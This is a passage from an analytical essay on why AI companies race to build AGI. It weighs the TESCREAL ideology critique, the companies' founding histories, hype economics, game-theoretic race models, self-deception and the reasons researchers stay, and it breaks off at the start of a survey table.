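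Eli Sennesh and James Hughes made the general version of this complaint on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with incompatible tenets. The "conspiracy theory" label is unfair, since Gebru and Torres rely on public links and their argument doesn't require a secret plot. The point about incompatible tenets is better. Hughes, for example, is a transhumanist who wants governments to make enhancement available to everybody, which the free-market Extropians would have strongly opposed.

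Gebru and Torres can answer that people who share an ideology still disagree. DAIR's page highlights Torres's observation that effective altruists' and effective accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". In their paper, Gebru and Torres present the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. They may be right about the distant future, but shared beliefs can't by themselves explain why Andreessen wants to go faster and Yudkowsky wants to stop. The two men must also differ in some other way, such as how hard they think alignment is or what they own.

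Other critics doubt that the shared ideas matter much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and argues that the thought experiments Torres finds sinister are ordinary exercises in academic ethics. A philosopher who compares a small risk to trillions of future people with a large harm today is often testing a principle, and may reject it because of the result. A quotation from such an exercise is therefore weaker evidence of a plan, but this defense doesn't apply to a company leader who cites the same reasoning to justify his actions.

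Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for the cosmist Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Legg also suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. Cosmism is therefore more relevant to the history of AGI than Habryka's joke implies.

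Gebru and Torres also give a history of eugenics. They describe a first wave, beginning with Francis Galton, that tried to control who had children, and a second, from the 1990s, that hoped to improve people through genetic engineering. They connect the two through transhumanism, which eugenicists developed in the twentieth century, and through what they call an obsession with IQ. Even if every link in this history is right, it gives little evidence about why anybody builds AGI, because people can inherit an idea without sharing its originators' reasons for holding it. The history matters more for the fourth premise, since contempt for some groups would make it easier to overlook harm to them.

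### How the three companies began

Demis Hassabis and Legg met at University College London and founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In August 2010, he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz recounts that they hoped to win over Thiel, one of the summit's backers, and that Hassabis caught his attention at a party by talking about chess. Thiel's venture firm and Tallinn, who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, were among DeepMind's first investors.

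Legg's interest went beyond the money. In a written interview that LessWrong published in 2011, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century". He said the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out soon after reaching human level might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. It is harder to tell whether Hassabis held singularitarian beliefs. A founder who wants to build AGI has reason to go to a party if he knows a rich man interested in AGI will be there, whatever he thinks of singularitarianism. But DeepMind's early slogan, about solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, was certainly a utopian promise.

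In February 2015, ten months before he and others launched OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a second post he thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, among others, for reading drafts. Thiel and Musk were among those who pledged money at the launch, when OpenAI described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

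Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AGI development stopped, so the praise is not fully reliable evidence, but it is consistent with the earlier documents.

Anthropic's links are the most recent. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, led the next round in 2022. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it outdated. By then Bankman-Fried was in prison for fraud, so people had good reason to drop the label whatever they believed. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it expected AI's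 impact to rival the industrial and scientific revolutions and wasn't confident that this would go well.

The second premise is therefore largely true. People from this milieu gave early funding to all three companies and persuaded at least some founders that AGI was possible when most researchers avoided the subject. That does not show what the founders took from it. Legg's interview and Altman's first post are mostly about the danger, and Anthropic gave its doubts as a reason for existing, whereas Torres, in *TESCREAL*, a reference entry that followed the 2024 paper, says the race emerged "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

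The same circles also produced much of the research on making advanced AI safe, through Yudkowsky's institute and the researchers whom effective altruists later funded. Gebru and Torres answer that a company that describes AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. Jaiswal summarises this argument under the heading of co-opting safety. That can happen, and the description is useful to a company whether or not its staff mean it. But if they do, they want to reduce the danger, however badly they go about it.

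Fear of a careless rival can also give a believer a reason to build advanced AI first. The movement may therefore have driven the companies, as Gebru and Torres say, partly by warning people about AI's dangers.

### Whether the founding still explains the companies

The leading AI companies may have moved on from their founders' ideology, as Cadbury did, but faster. John Cadbury, a Quaker who opposed drinking, sold cocoa in Victorian Birmingham as an alternative to alcohol, but the temperance movement doesn't explain why the company sells chocolate today. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and Anthropic has since taken billions from Amazon and Google. These investors can seek a return without wanting a singularity.

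The comparison is imperfect because Altman and Amodei still run the companies they helped found. A founder can also build his beliefs into a company through its charter, the people he hires and the goal he sets, and these can last after his own opinions change. Judging whether they have lasted requires evidence of how the company behaves now, which a list of its first investors can't provide.

Companies without this ancestry have adopted the same goal. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, has described AGI as its goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's top objective. Extropian influence probably doesn't explain all of this. Gebru and Torres could reply that these firms were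 copying a race that believers had started, which is plausible for Meta and Alibaba. Even so, the race might now continue without those believers.

The goal is also older than the movement. In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says researchers adopted the term AGI to get back to that ambition after years in which their field had concentrated on single tasks such as chess. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, has complained that the TESCREAL account is polemical and leaves out other strands of the field's history. Legg and Goertzel belonged to the AI research tradition as well as the futurist one, so we can't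 tell from their choice of the term AGI which mattered more to them.

### Why a business would pursue something so vague

Gebru and Torres make an engineering argument about vagueness. A company that builds a bridge or a program for reading X-rays can specify what the product is for and test whether it does that, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification. Jaiswal reports their conclusion that nobody can design appropriate tests for what such a system should and shouldn't be used for. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which presents their paper to general readers, adds that the builders don't agree on a definition of AGI.

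However, AGI also has a clear business case. OpenAI's charter, in a definition that Globaia lists, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would compete for a large part of what the world spends on wages, so investors could find it attractive without holding singularitarian beliefs. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, recounts that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which is a poor definition of intelligence but a plainly commercial goal.

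Leaving a product's uses undefined can also be a commercial advantage. The makers of the first personal computers didn't foresee most of the machines' uses, and they profited from those that customers invented. A company that releases a general-purpose AI system can likewise find out what sells. Gebru and Torres are right that undefined uses make a system harder to test, but a company seeking revenue has a motive to build one anyway.

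The third premise was much stronger in 2010, when DeepMind had no product and could not say when it would have one. An ordinary investor had little reason to prefer DeepMind to a company with customers, which helps to explain why Hassabis and Legg looked for money at a singularity conference. The premise supports a claim about who was willing to start this work, but it became much weaker once general systems had paying users.

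### Whether the promise makes harm acceptable

Gebru and Torres care at least as much about AI's present harms as about any future disaster. They point to the energy large models use, data sets too big to document, and the exploitation of workers. They say these burdens fall mainly on marginalised people while companies talk about benefiting humanity. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* shows the reasoning they have in mind. He concedes that the story will not be entirely positive but says "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to find a way through the risks.

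Someone can accept this part of the argument without believing in superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do. He says many people at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hold that belief. His explanation requires them to believe they are in a race as well as to hope for utopia. Someone who expected utopia but saw no competitor could take the time to be careful, and on Bostrom's figures would have strong reason to do so.

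It is difficult to tell how much the promise of utopia adds to a company's tolerance for harm, because companies that make no such promise also burn fuel, underpay contractors and use other people's data. Evidence that believers tolerate more harm than comparable firms do would help support the fourth premise, but the paper's sources are better suited to tracing ideas than to making that comparison.

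In Truthdig in April 2025, Torres described powerful people in Silicon Valley as followers of a new religion that treats humanity as a transitional species. The Center for Genetics and Society reports Torres's view that many technology leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, and that this helps explain their obsession with AGI. Torres had argued in 2024 that belief made people careless about a danger, but now claims that they also want an outcome Torres counts as extinction. That is a claim about purpose, so it needs evidence of what each leader wants.

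Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) applies this argument to Altman and Amodei, whom Torres calls products of the movement. Torres first writes that both men believe, "it seems", that only a superintelligence can let people upload their minds and colonise the universe. By the end of the article, Torres drops the qualification and says they are "driven by bizarre TESCREAL fantasies", including the purchase of whole galaxies. The evidence consists mainly of Amodei's remarks about changing human biology and Altman's about merging with machines. These remarks show that both men find such futures conceivable, and that Altman finds them appealing, but not that either would stop building AI if uploading proved impossible.

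Torres also cites what the companies failed to do as evidence. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI never set this up, and Torres says Altman was "outright lying". He may have been, but people also abandon plans they sincerely made, particularly when the plans are expensive.

Torres makes a stronger point in complaining that nobody asked the public. The article cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while a tenth were more excited than concerned. Torres infers that voters would probably end the enterprise, which goes beyond what the poll asked. But the complaint about consent doesn't depend on the companies' motives, because a company that imposed the same risks purely for revenue would owe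 the public the same explanation.

### Singularity talk as promotion

Some scholars read the grand statements as a way of raising money and gaining influence. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype from what he calls deep hype. With ordinary hype, people are promised something soon and lose interest when it doesn't arrive. Deep hype is built on the promise of transforming civilisation at some indefinite date. Nobody can check that promise yet, so attention and investment can last much longer.

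Vagueness helps to sustain the ideology. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts broad technologies with narrow ones such as insulin, which either works or doesn't. If a broad technology disappoints in one use, its promoters can point to another. He also describes uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will come, what it will be worth and what it might do to governments and economies. Investors fill these gaps with stories, which he calls sociotechnical fictions because they have the authority of science but describe things that don't exist yet.

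Venture capital suits such stories because investors can profit before the promise comes true. Suppose a fund buys a share of a company valued at $1 billion, and two years later someone else invests at a valuation of $10 billion. The first fund's stake is worth far more on paper, although nobody has built AGI. Both investors have a reason to keep others believing the story. This incentive explains vague goals without assuming that anyone expects utopia, so it is a direct alternative to the third premise.

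The view that these predictions are promotional hype fits some statements better than others. Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. A promoter who wanted to avoid being checked wouldn't choose a date two years away. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't exclude ideology either. He thinks that belief and finance support each other, and that the hype advances a programme that is both longtermist and cyberlibertarian, meaning hostile to democratic control of technology and markets.

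Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks closely at how that essay and Altman's *The Intelligence Age* persuade their readers. Altman's has about 1,000 words and reads like prophecy, while Amodei's has about 10,000 and reads like cautious science. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- Each writer sets himself apart from the prophets and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, before predicting a doubled human lifespan and the defeat of most diseases.
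- Each presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences and sums up years of contested research as "deep learning worked".
- Each admits to risks, then returns to the optimistic forecast without changing it.
- Each makes companies like his own seem indispensable while barely mentioning competitors, investors or revenue.

Barkett says Amodei's contradiction is "not evidence of bad faith". He agrees that a sceptic could reasonably see the essays as signals to investors and regulators, but considers that reading incomplete. In his view, an executive who writes this way also helps to create the role of steward of humanity's future and takes on its interests. If so, asking whether Altman really believes his essay may miss that his job shaped both the essay and the belief.

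Barkett argues that two rivals with every incentive to sound different wouldn't write such similar essays unless their position pushed them to. He allows that imitation and shared market pressures may have contributed. Torres would favour another explanation, that Altman and Amodei may write alike because they learned to think about AGI in the same circle. Amodei was already reading Altman's drafts in 2015, as were Karnofsky and the head of MIRI. Two essays aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an essay from outside that circle would help, and Zuckerberg published one in July 2025. *Personal Superintelligence* also describes superintelligence as close, promises a new era for individuals, and deals with safety briefly. That favours Barkett's explanation over the shared circle, though Zuckerberg may have copied the genre.

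The strongest evidence against the view that these warnings are promotional is that some people made them before they had much to sell. In 2011 Legg told the readers of a small website that the technology he was working on might kill everyone. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI was founded. This does not prove that either man was sincere later, but it makes it unlikely that they invented their beliefs for investors.

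Even if the reading were right and today's leaders privately expected neither utopia nor catastrophe, the first two premises would still hold as history, because the founders would still have taken their money and vocabulary from these movements. The third would fail, because a vague goal would show only that vagueness raises money. The fourth would fail as an account of the leaders, who couldn't be excusing harm for a utopia they didn't expect, but it could still be true of the people they persuaded. An engineer who takes a lower salary to help bring about the singularity, or a minister who waives a rule because superintelligence is coming, acts on the belief even if the person who persuaded them didn't share it.

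## Explanations from money, rivalry and self-deception

A group of companies could cause a catastrophe even if nobody in them wanted one or expected a utopia. Each developer would need only a reason to hurry and a way to feel comfortable about the risk. People who explain the AI race this way say rivalry and money make developers hurry, and self-deception, habit and honest disagreement let them carry on.

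### Racing when nobody wants a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

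In the model, every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, so no team gains anything from a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ and enmity are both 1 and neither of two teams knows how capable it is, they choose the same safety level s, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, which adds s points to its chance of winning safely. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point riskier, which subtracts half a point. A team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever s is above one half. Both teams end up at one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had taken every precaution,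 each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster.

The table shows what the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give for other cases, with µ still at 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
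| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every case, and a race among five teams is more dangerous than a race between two. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, so it drops most of its precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions just enough to discourage the runner-up, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. With enmity at 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

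These percentages illustrate how a race works and aren't forecasts. If µ is 2, so that skill matters more than taking risks, two teams that don't know their capabilities take every precaution even when enmity is 1. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* also objected that developers need some safety for a system to be effective. That is true when the fault is ignoring users' instructions, because nobody would buy such a product, but it applies less to a fault that appears only once a system is powerful enough to do serious harm.

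In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only if at least one firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits forever. The firms care about no other harm.

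If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, permanent racing isn't stable, because even a greedy firm wants to stay in business. At levels in between, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. Two firms could therefore endanger everyone just because each expects the other to race.

Profit alone is a weak reason for restraint, though. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep pace with safety research, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that both firms do better by racing as long as that risk is below about 5%. A firm that also cared about the people who would die would slow down at a much lower risk.

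The two models have different implications for secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. In the earlier model, teams cannot respond to one another, so what a team knows affects only how much risk it takes. Real companies watch and respond to one another over years, so the later model is the better guide here.

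How much danger a company will accept also depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who consider coming second infinitely bad will race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. Someone who believes that the first superintelligence will give its owner permanent control of the world might see losing that way.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disputes that competition leaves companies so little choice. He says the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own, according to the Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives his view some support if the danger is high, because a firm that pauses can then rely partly on its rival's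 wish to avoid disaster.

### Joining the race to make it safer

Someone who thinks the race is a terrible idea may still decide to join it. Take again the developer who expects a 10% risk from his own system and a 20% risk from a rival's. If he has an even chance of finishing first, joining reduces the overall risk to 15%.

But if competition makes both sides hurry, and the haste adds more than five percentage points to each side's risk, joining has made everyone less safe. If the rival also puts its own risk at 10% and the newcomer's at 20%, the two sides' estimates can't both be right. If the true figure is 20% for each, the newcomer has added a second competitor without improving safety. Five companies could each join because they sincerely believe they are the safest.

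Groups that underestimate their own risk are also the most likely to join the race. Bostrom calls this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten groups could each build a dangerous system, the true risk is 20%, and their estimates range from 5% to 40%. If each group goes ahead when it estimates the risk at below 10%, one optimistic group is enough to endanger everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI and cites a survey that found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

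Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another drawback of racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by studying existing systems. If a race halves the time between generations of models, researchers have half as long to study each generation, so they know less about safety when AI reaches a given level of capability. A newcomer that funds a lot of safety research may offset some of this loss, but it also has to offset the speed it adds to the race.

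Ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Anthropic must build stronger models faster to lead on safety, and so speeds up the race its own staff fear. Some early employees reportedly looked into buying isolated land as a refuge in case the technology got out of control. This suggests that they didn't want a catastrophe, but also that they thought the danger was serious and carried on anyway.

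Musk has given a reason for developing AI that doesn't depend on being safer than anyone else. In June 2025 he said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the Terminator real. He then realised that it was happening with or without him, and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him. If Musk meant this, curiosity and resignation were enough to make him take part.

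### Cutting corners for money

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite an estimate by Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars. Even a small chance of earning a share of that value could justify a huge investment, whatever the investor thinks about the singularity.

In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careless companies can still succeed because "Corner-cutting is often competitive." Their examples are Volkswagen and Boeing, both still giants of their industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because of flaws in a flight control system that, Yudkowsky and Soares say, managers knew about and downplayed.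 In both cases they see pressure to get high-performing products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors.

Volkswagen deliberately deceived regulators to sell cars, and dirtier air was a side effect. Boeing had every reason to want its aircraft to fly safely. So even proof that an AI company had knowingly misled the public about a danger would not show that it wanted the danger.

Two companies that survived cutting corners can't show how often it is profitable, because the companies that did it and collapsed are missing from the comparison. Boeing also had to pay for its mistakes, and that prospect gives manufacturers some reason to be careful. A company that caused human extinction would never face a lawsuit or lose a customer, so these penalties would not deter it from the worst outcome.

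In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace explains why executives may risk a disaster that would kill them too, though the prospect of dying ought to deter them more than any fine. She imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet built. He knows that models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that this one is large enough. Cancelling the project would badly damage his career. If the damage equals a tenth of the value he places on his career, he should cancel only if he values humanity's future more than ten times as much as his career.

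Competition makes this worse. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that someone else would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, cancelling removes only 0.2 percentage points of risk. To justify cancelling, he would then have to value humanity's future more than fifty times as much as his career. Someone can care a great deal about other people and still not value their future that highly. He may also face the same choice again with every new model.

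His customers face a similar choice. In another of Grace's examples, a customer can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The customer believes that AI systems like this are gradually taking power away from humanity, and minds, but chooses the AI lawyer because one purchase makes so little difference. The developer's revenue comes from many reasonable decisions like this.

### Self-deception and drift

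Bengio and colleagues think psychology matters as well as money. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda's work on motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches a conclusion because he wants it to be true while believing he has weighed the evidence fairly. A developer may reason this way because he wants to keep his salary, gain power or think of himself as good. They also treat ideology as one cause among several, mentioning groups that pursue a utopia with little care for the risks and individuals who want AI to replace humanity.

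Motivated reasoning can affect people's conclusions about AI without making the danger look small. Money evidently didn't create the leaders' belief in the danger, since several of them voiced it before they had companies, as Alexander (2026) also notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. But money may have affected what they concluded from that belief, since it is convenient for founders to think that they should build AI themselves because it could kill everyone.

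Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives only half believe their own warnings. A person can follow an argument and repeat its conclusion without expecting it to come true the way he expects traffic when crossing a road. The two also notice that people who talk about the end of the world often show no grief or horror. They admit that their suspicion is a guess, and people who are truly afraid may also stay calm in public. If the guess is right, these executives' culpability is harder to classify, because recklessness requires them to be conscious of the risk.

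People also get used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design didn't allow for such damage. Engineers examined it, decided it was tolerable and approved further flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, so the next case had to be worse to cause alarm. On the morning of Challenger's launch, unusual cold stiffened the seals, and they failed. In Vaughan's account, people followed their procedures and came to accept more damage over time, without anyone setting out to gamble with the crew's lives.

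An AI company can drift in the same way if each release without a catastrophe makes a slightly greater risk acceptable next time. Uneventful releases are evidence that similar models are safe, just as earlier flights were some evidence about launches in mild weather. They are much weaker evidence about a model with new abilities. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and blamed culture as well as gaps in the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's complaint that companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

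A whole profession can settle on the wrong standard. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of anaesthetists, who for more than two decades from the 1950s lost between one and ten patients in 10,000. They studied safety extensively, but the death rate looked low compared with the risks of surgery, so they treated each death as bad luck. Simple monitoring standards later cut the rate about a hundredfold. Engineers usually design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. AI researchers casually discuss a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is at least ten thousand times higher.

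A contributor to *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that anyone joining a leading AI company guard against this kind of drift by living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company and publicly committing to limits on what they would tolerate. These precautions make sense only if ordinary comfort and loyalty can change what a careful person believes.

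### When the belief follows the job

Successionism may itself be partly a product of working on AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, describes an engineer who knows the arguments about the danger and spends every day making AI more capable. This conflict is painful because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The engineer may also be sad that machines will surpass human achievements, afraid of extinction, and reluctant to oppose something that looks inevitable. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of these feelings, because it lets him see himself as a hero and the loss as progress.

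Kulveit argues that people try out and pass on many justifications, and that the ones that best relieve the discomfort survive. He largely leaves aside whether these beliefs are true. He considers successionism a less common result than justifications such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" or "the risk is not that high". He expects the pressure to find such justifications to be strongest among people close to AGI development, and to grow as AGI approaches.

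If he is right, a survey that found successionists in AI companies wouldn't show that successionism had brought them there. An engineer might have joined for the money, become uneasy and adopted the belief later. The belief could still affect his later actions, for example by making him less willing to report a problem.

One reader objected that you could write much the same essay about AI safety. Its campaigners can also see themselves as heroes, and their belief gives them a community and a purpose. The objection is fair, because explaining why a belief is comforting doesn't show that it is false, and either side can use such an explanation to avoid answering the other's arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in doom, and had notes on the subject but no draft yet. The timing of a person's statements is better evidence of motive, since someone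 who argued for machine succession before working on AI didn't adopt the view to feel better about the job.

### Why worried researchers stay

Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry hadn't taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, adds that a colleague agreed with him but still works there, so people who share the same fear can decide differently about whether to stay.

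In *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don’t AI Researchers Quit?* (2023), Daniel Eth lists seven reasons for staying. Some researchers think their own work isn't risky, or that AGI is far enough away for them to carry on for now. Others consider AGI inevitable and expect it to go better if they are involved, or think AI will remove more global danger than it adds. Some are committed to science for its own sake. Some believe the benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction. Only the seventh group thinks AGI would be worth it even if it caused human extinction. Eth doesn't say how common each reason is, but he shows that staying despite the fear is weak evidence of successionism.

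Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, as Smartmania reports from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Staff may also have power that outsiders lack. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their employees will come to see their employer as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

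Critics doubt that this kind of presence protects anyone. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models can also help companies turn those models into products, and that companies change direction under competitive pressure whatever their safety staff want. A researcher who makes a model more obedient reduces one danger, but may also help her employer sell it and fund a more powerful one. Whether she does more good than harm depends partly on what the company would have done without her, which nobody can observe, so she could be badly wrong about her effect without being dishonest.

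Some people stay for a while, then decide they were wrong. New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to a summary in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, they had known about the risks from the start, and for some the danger was a reason to join, but they came to trust the companies and their leaders less. Coxon said the job had at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others.

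Many other developers have never been very worried. Bengio and colleagues say they know of no compelling argument that the risks are insignificant, but people can disagree honestly about that. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), published in New Scientist, attributes this lack of worry to the field's history. After several waves of hype ended in disappointment, most AI researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and turned to narrower tasks. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. A researcher who did this may have been negligent, but wasn't knowingly endangering anyone.

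Others may have no settled opinion. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that most machine learning researchers hold no belief that a probability of catastrophe would accurately describe. They will give a number if asked in a survey, but may never have used it to decide anything. Someone who answers "10 per cent" has not necessarily weighed a one-in-ten chance of extinction and accepted it.

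### Why anyone started

Rivalry, money and habit better explain why companies continue than why anyone founded them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no competitor would gain nothing by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team wants to build AI, by giving success a value of 1. In 2010, DeepMind's founders had no comparably ambitious rival whose lead they had to fear.

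The reasons people give today may be newer than the decisions they are meant to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers often justify their work by saying that China will do it first if they don't, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who truly thought both outcomes terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Fear of China may be a sincere reason to stay in the race now, but it can't explain why founders who weren't thinking about China started their companies.

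Ordinary motives can partly explain how AI development began. Investors sometimes back long shots that have no revenue, and scientists pursue hard problems because they find them fascinating. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 talented executives could attract tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. They also think the field selected for optimists. They write that some people at the time expected alignment to be truly difficult, but that none of them founded OpenAI.

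All of these explanations depend on somebody having taken AGI seriously when most researchers didn't. People will fund AGI for profit only if they think it is possible, and will fund work to make it safe only if they think it is coming. The founding histories show that the early companies found such people largely in singularitarian and related circles. The ideological account therefore explains the start of the race better, provided it claims only that the founders thought AGI was possible and immensely important. That belief can lead to recklessness without any wish for danger. Later founders needed less of it, because they could point to a company that was already trying to build AGI, as Musk says he did with Google.

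## How many developers hold such views, and what a few of them could do

Krueger told the Canadian committee that "some people" in AI would like machines to replace humanity, but nobody has counted them. Researchers have measured how dangerous AI developers think AI is, but the few figures for how many would accept replacement are guesses. The number may matter less than what positions these people hold, because a founder who controls a company can do far more than an engineer with the same views.

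### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of four surveys that Katja Grace's group has run since 2016. Grace invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Many of them work at universities, so they aren't a sample of AI company staff.

| Year of survey | People invited | Replies | Median estimate |
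|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 1,600 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
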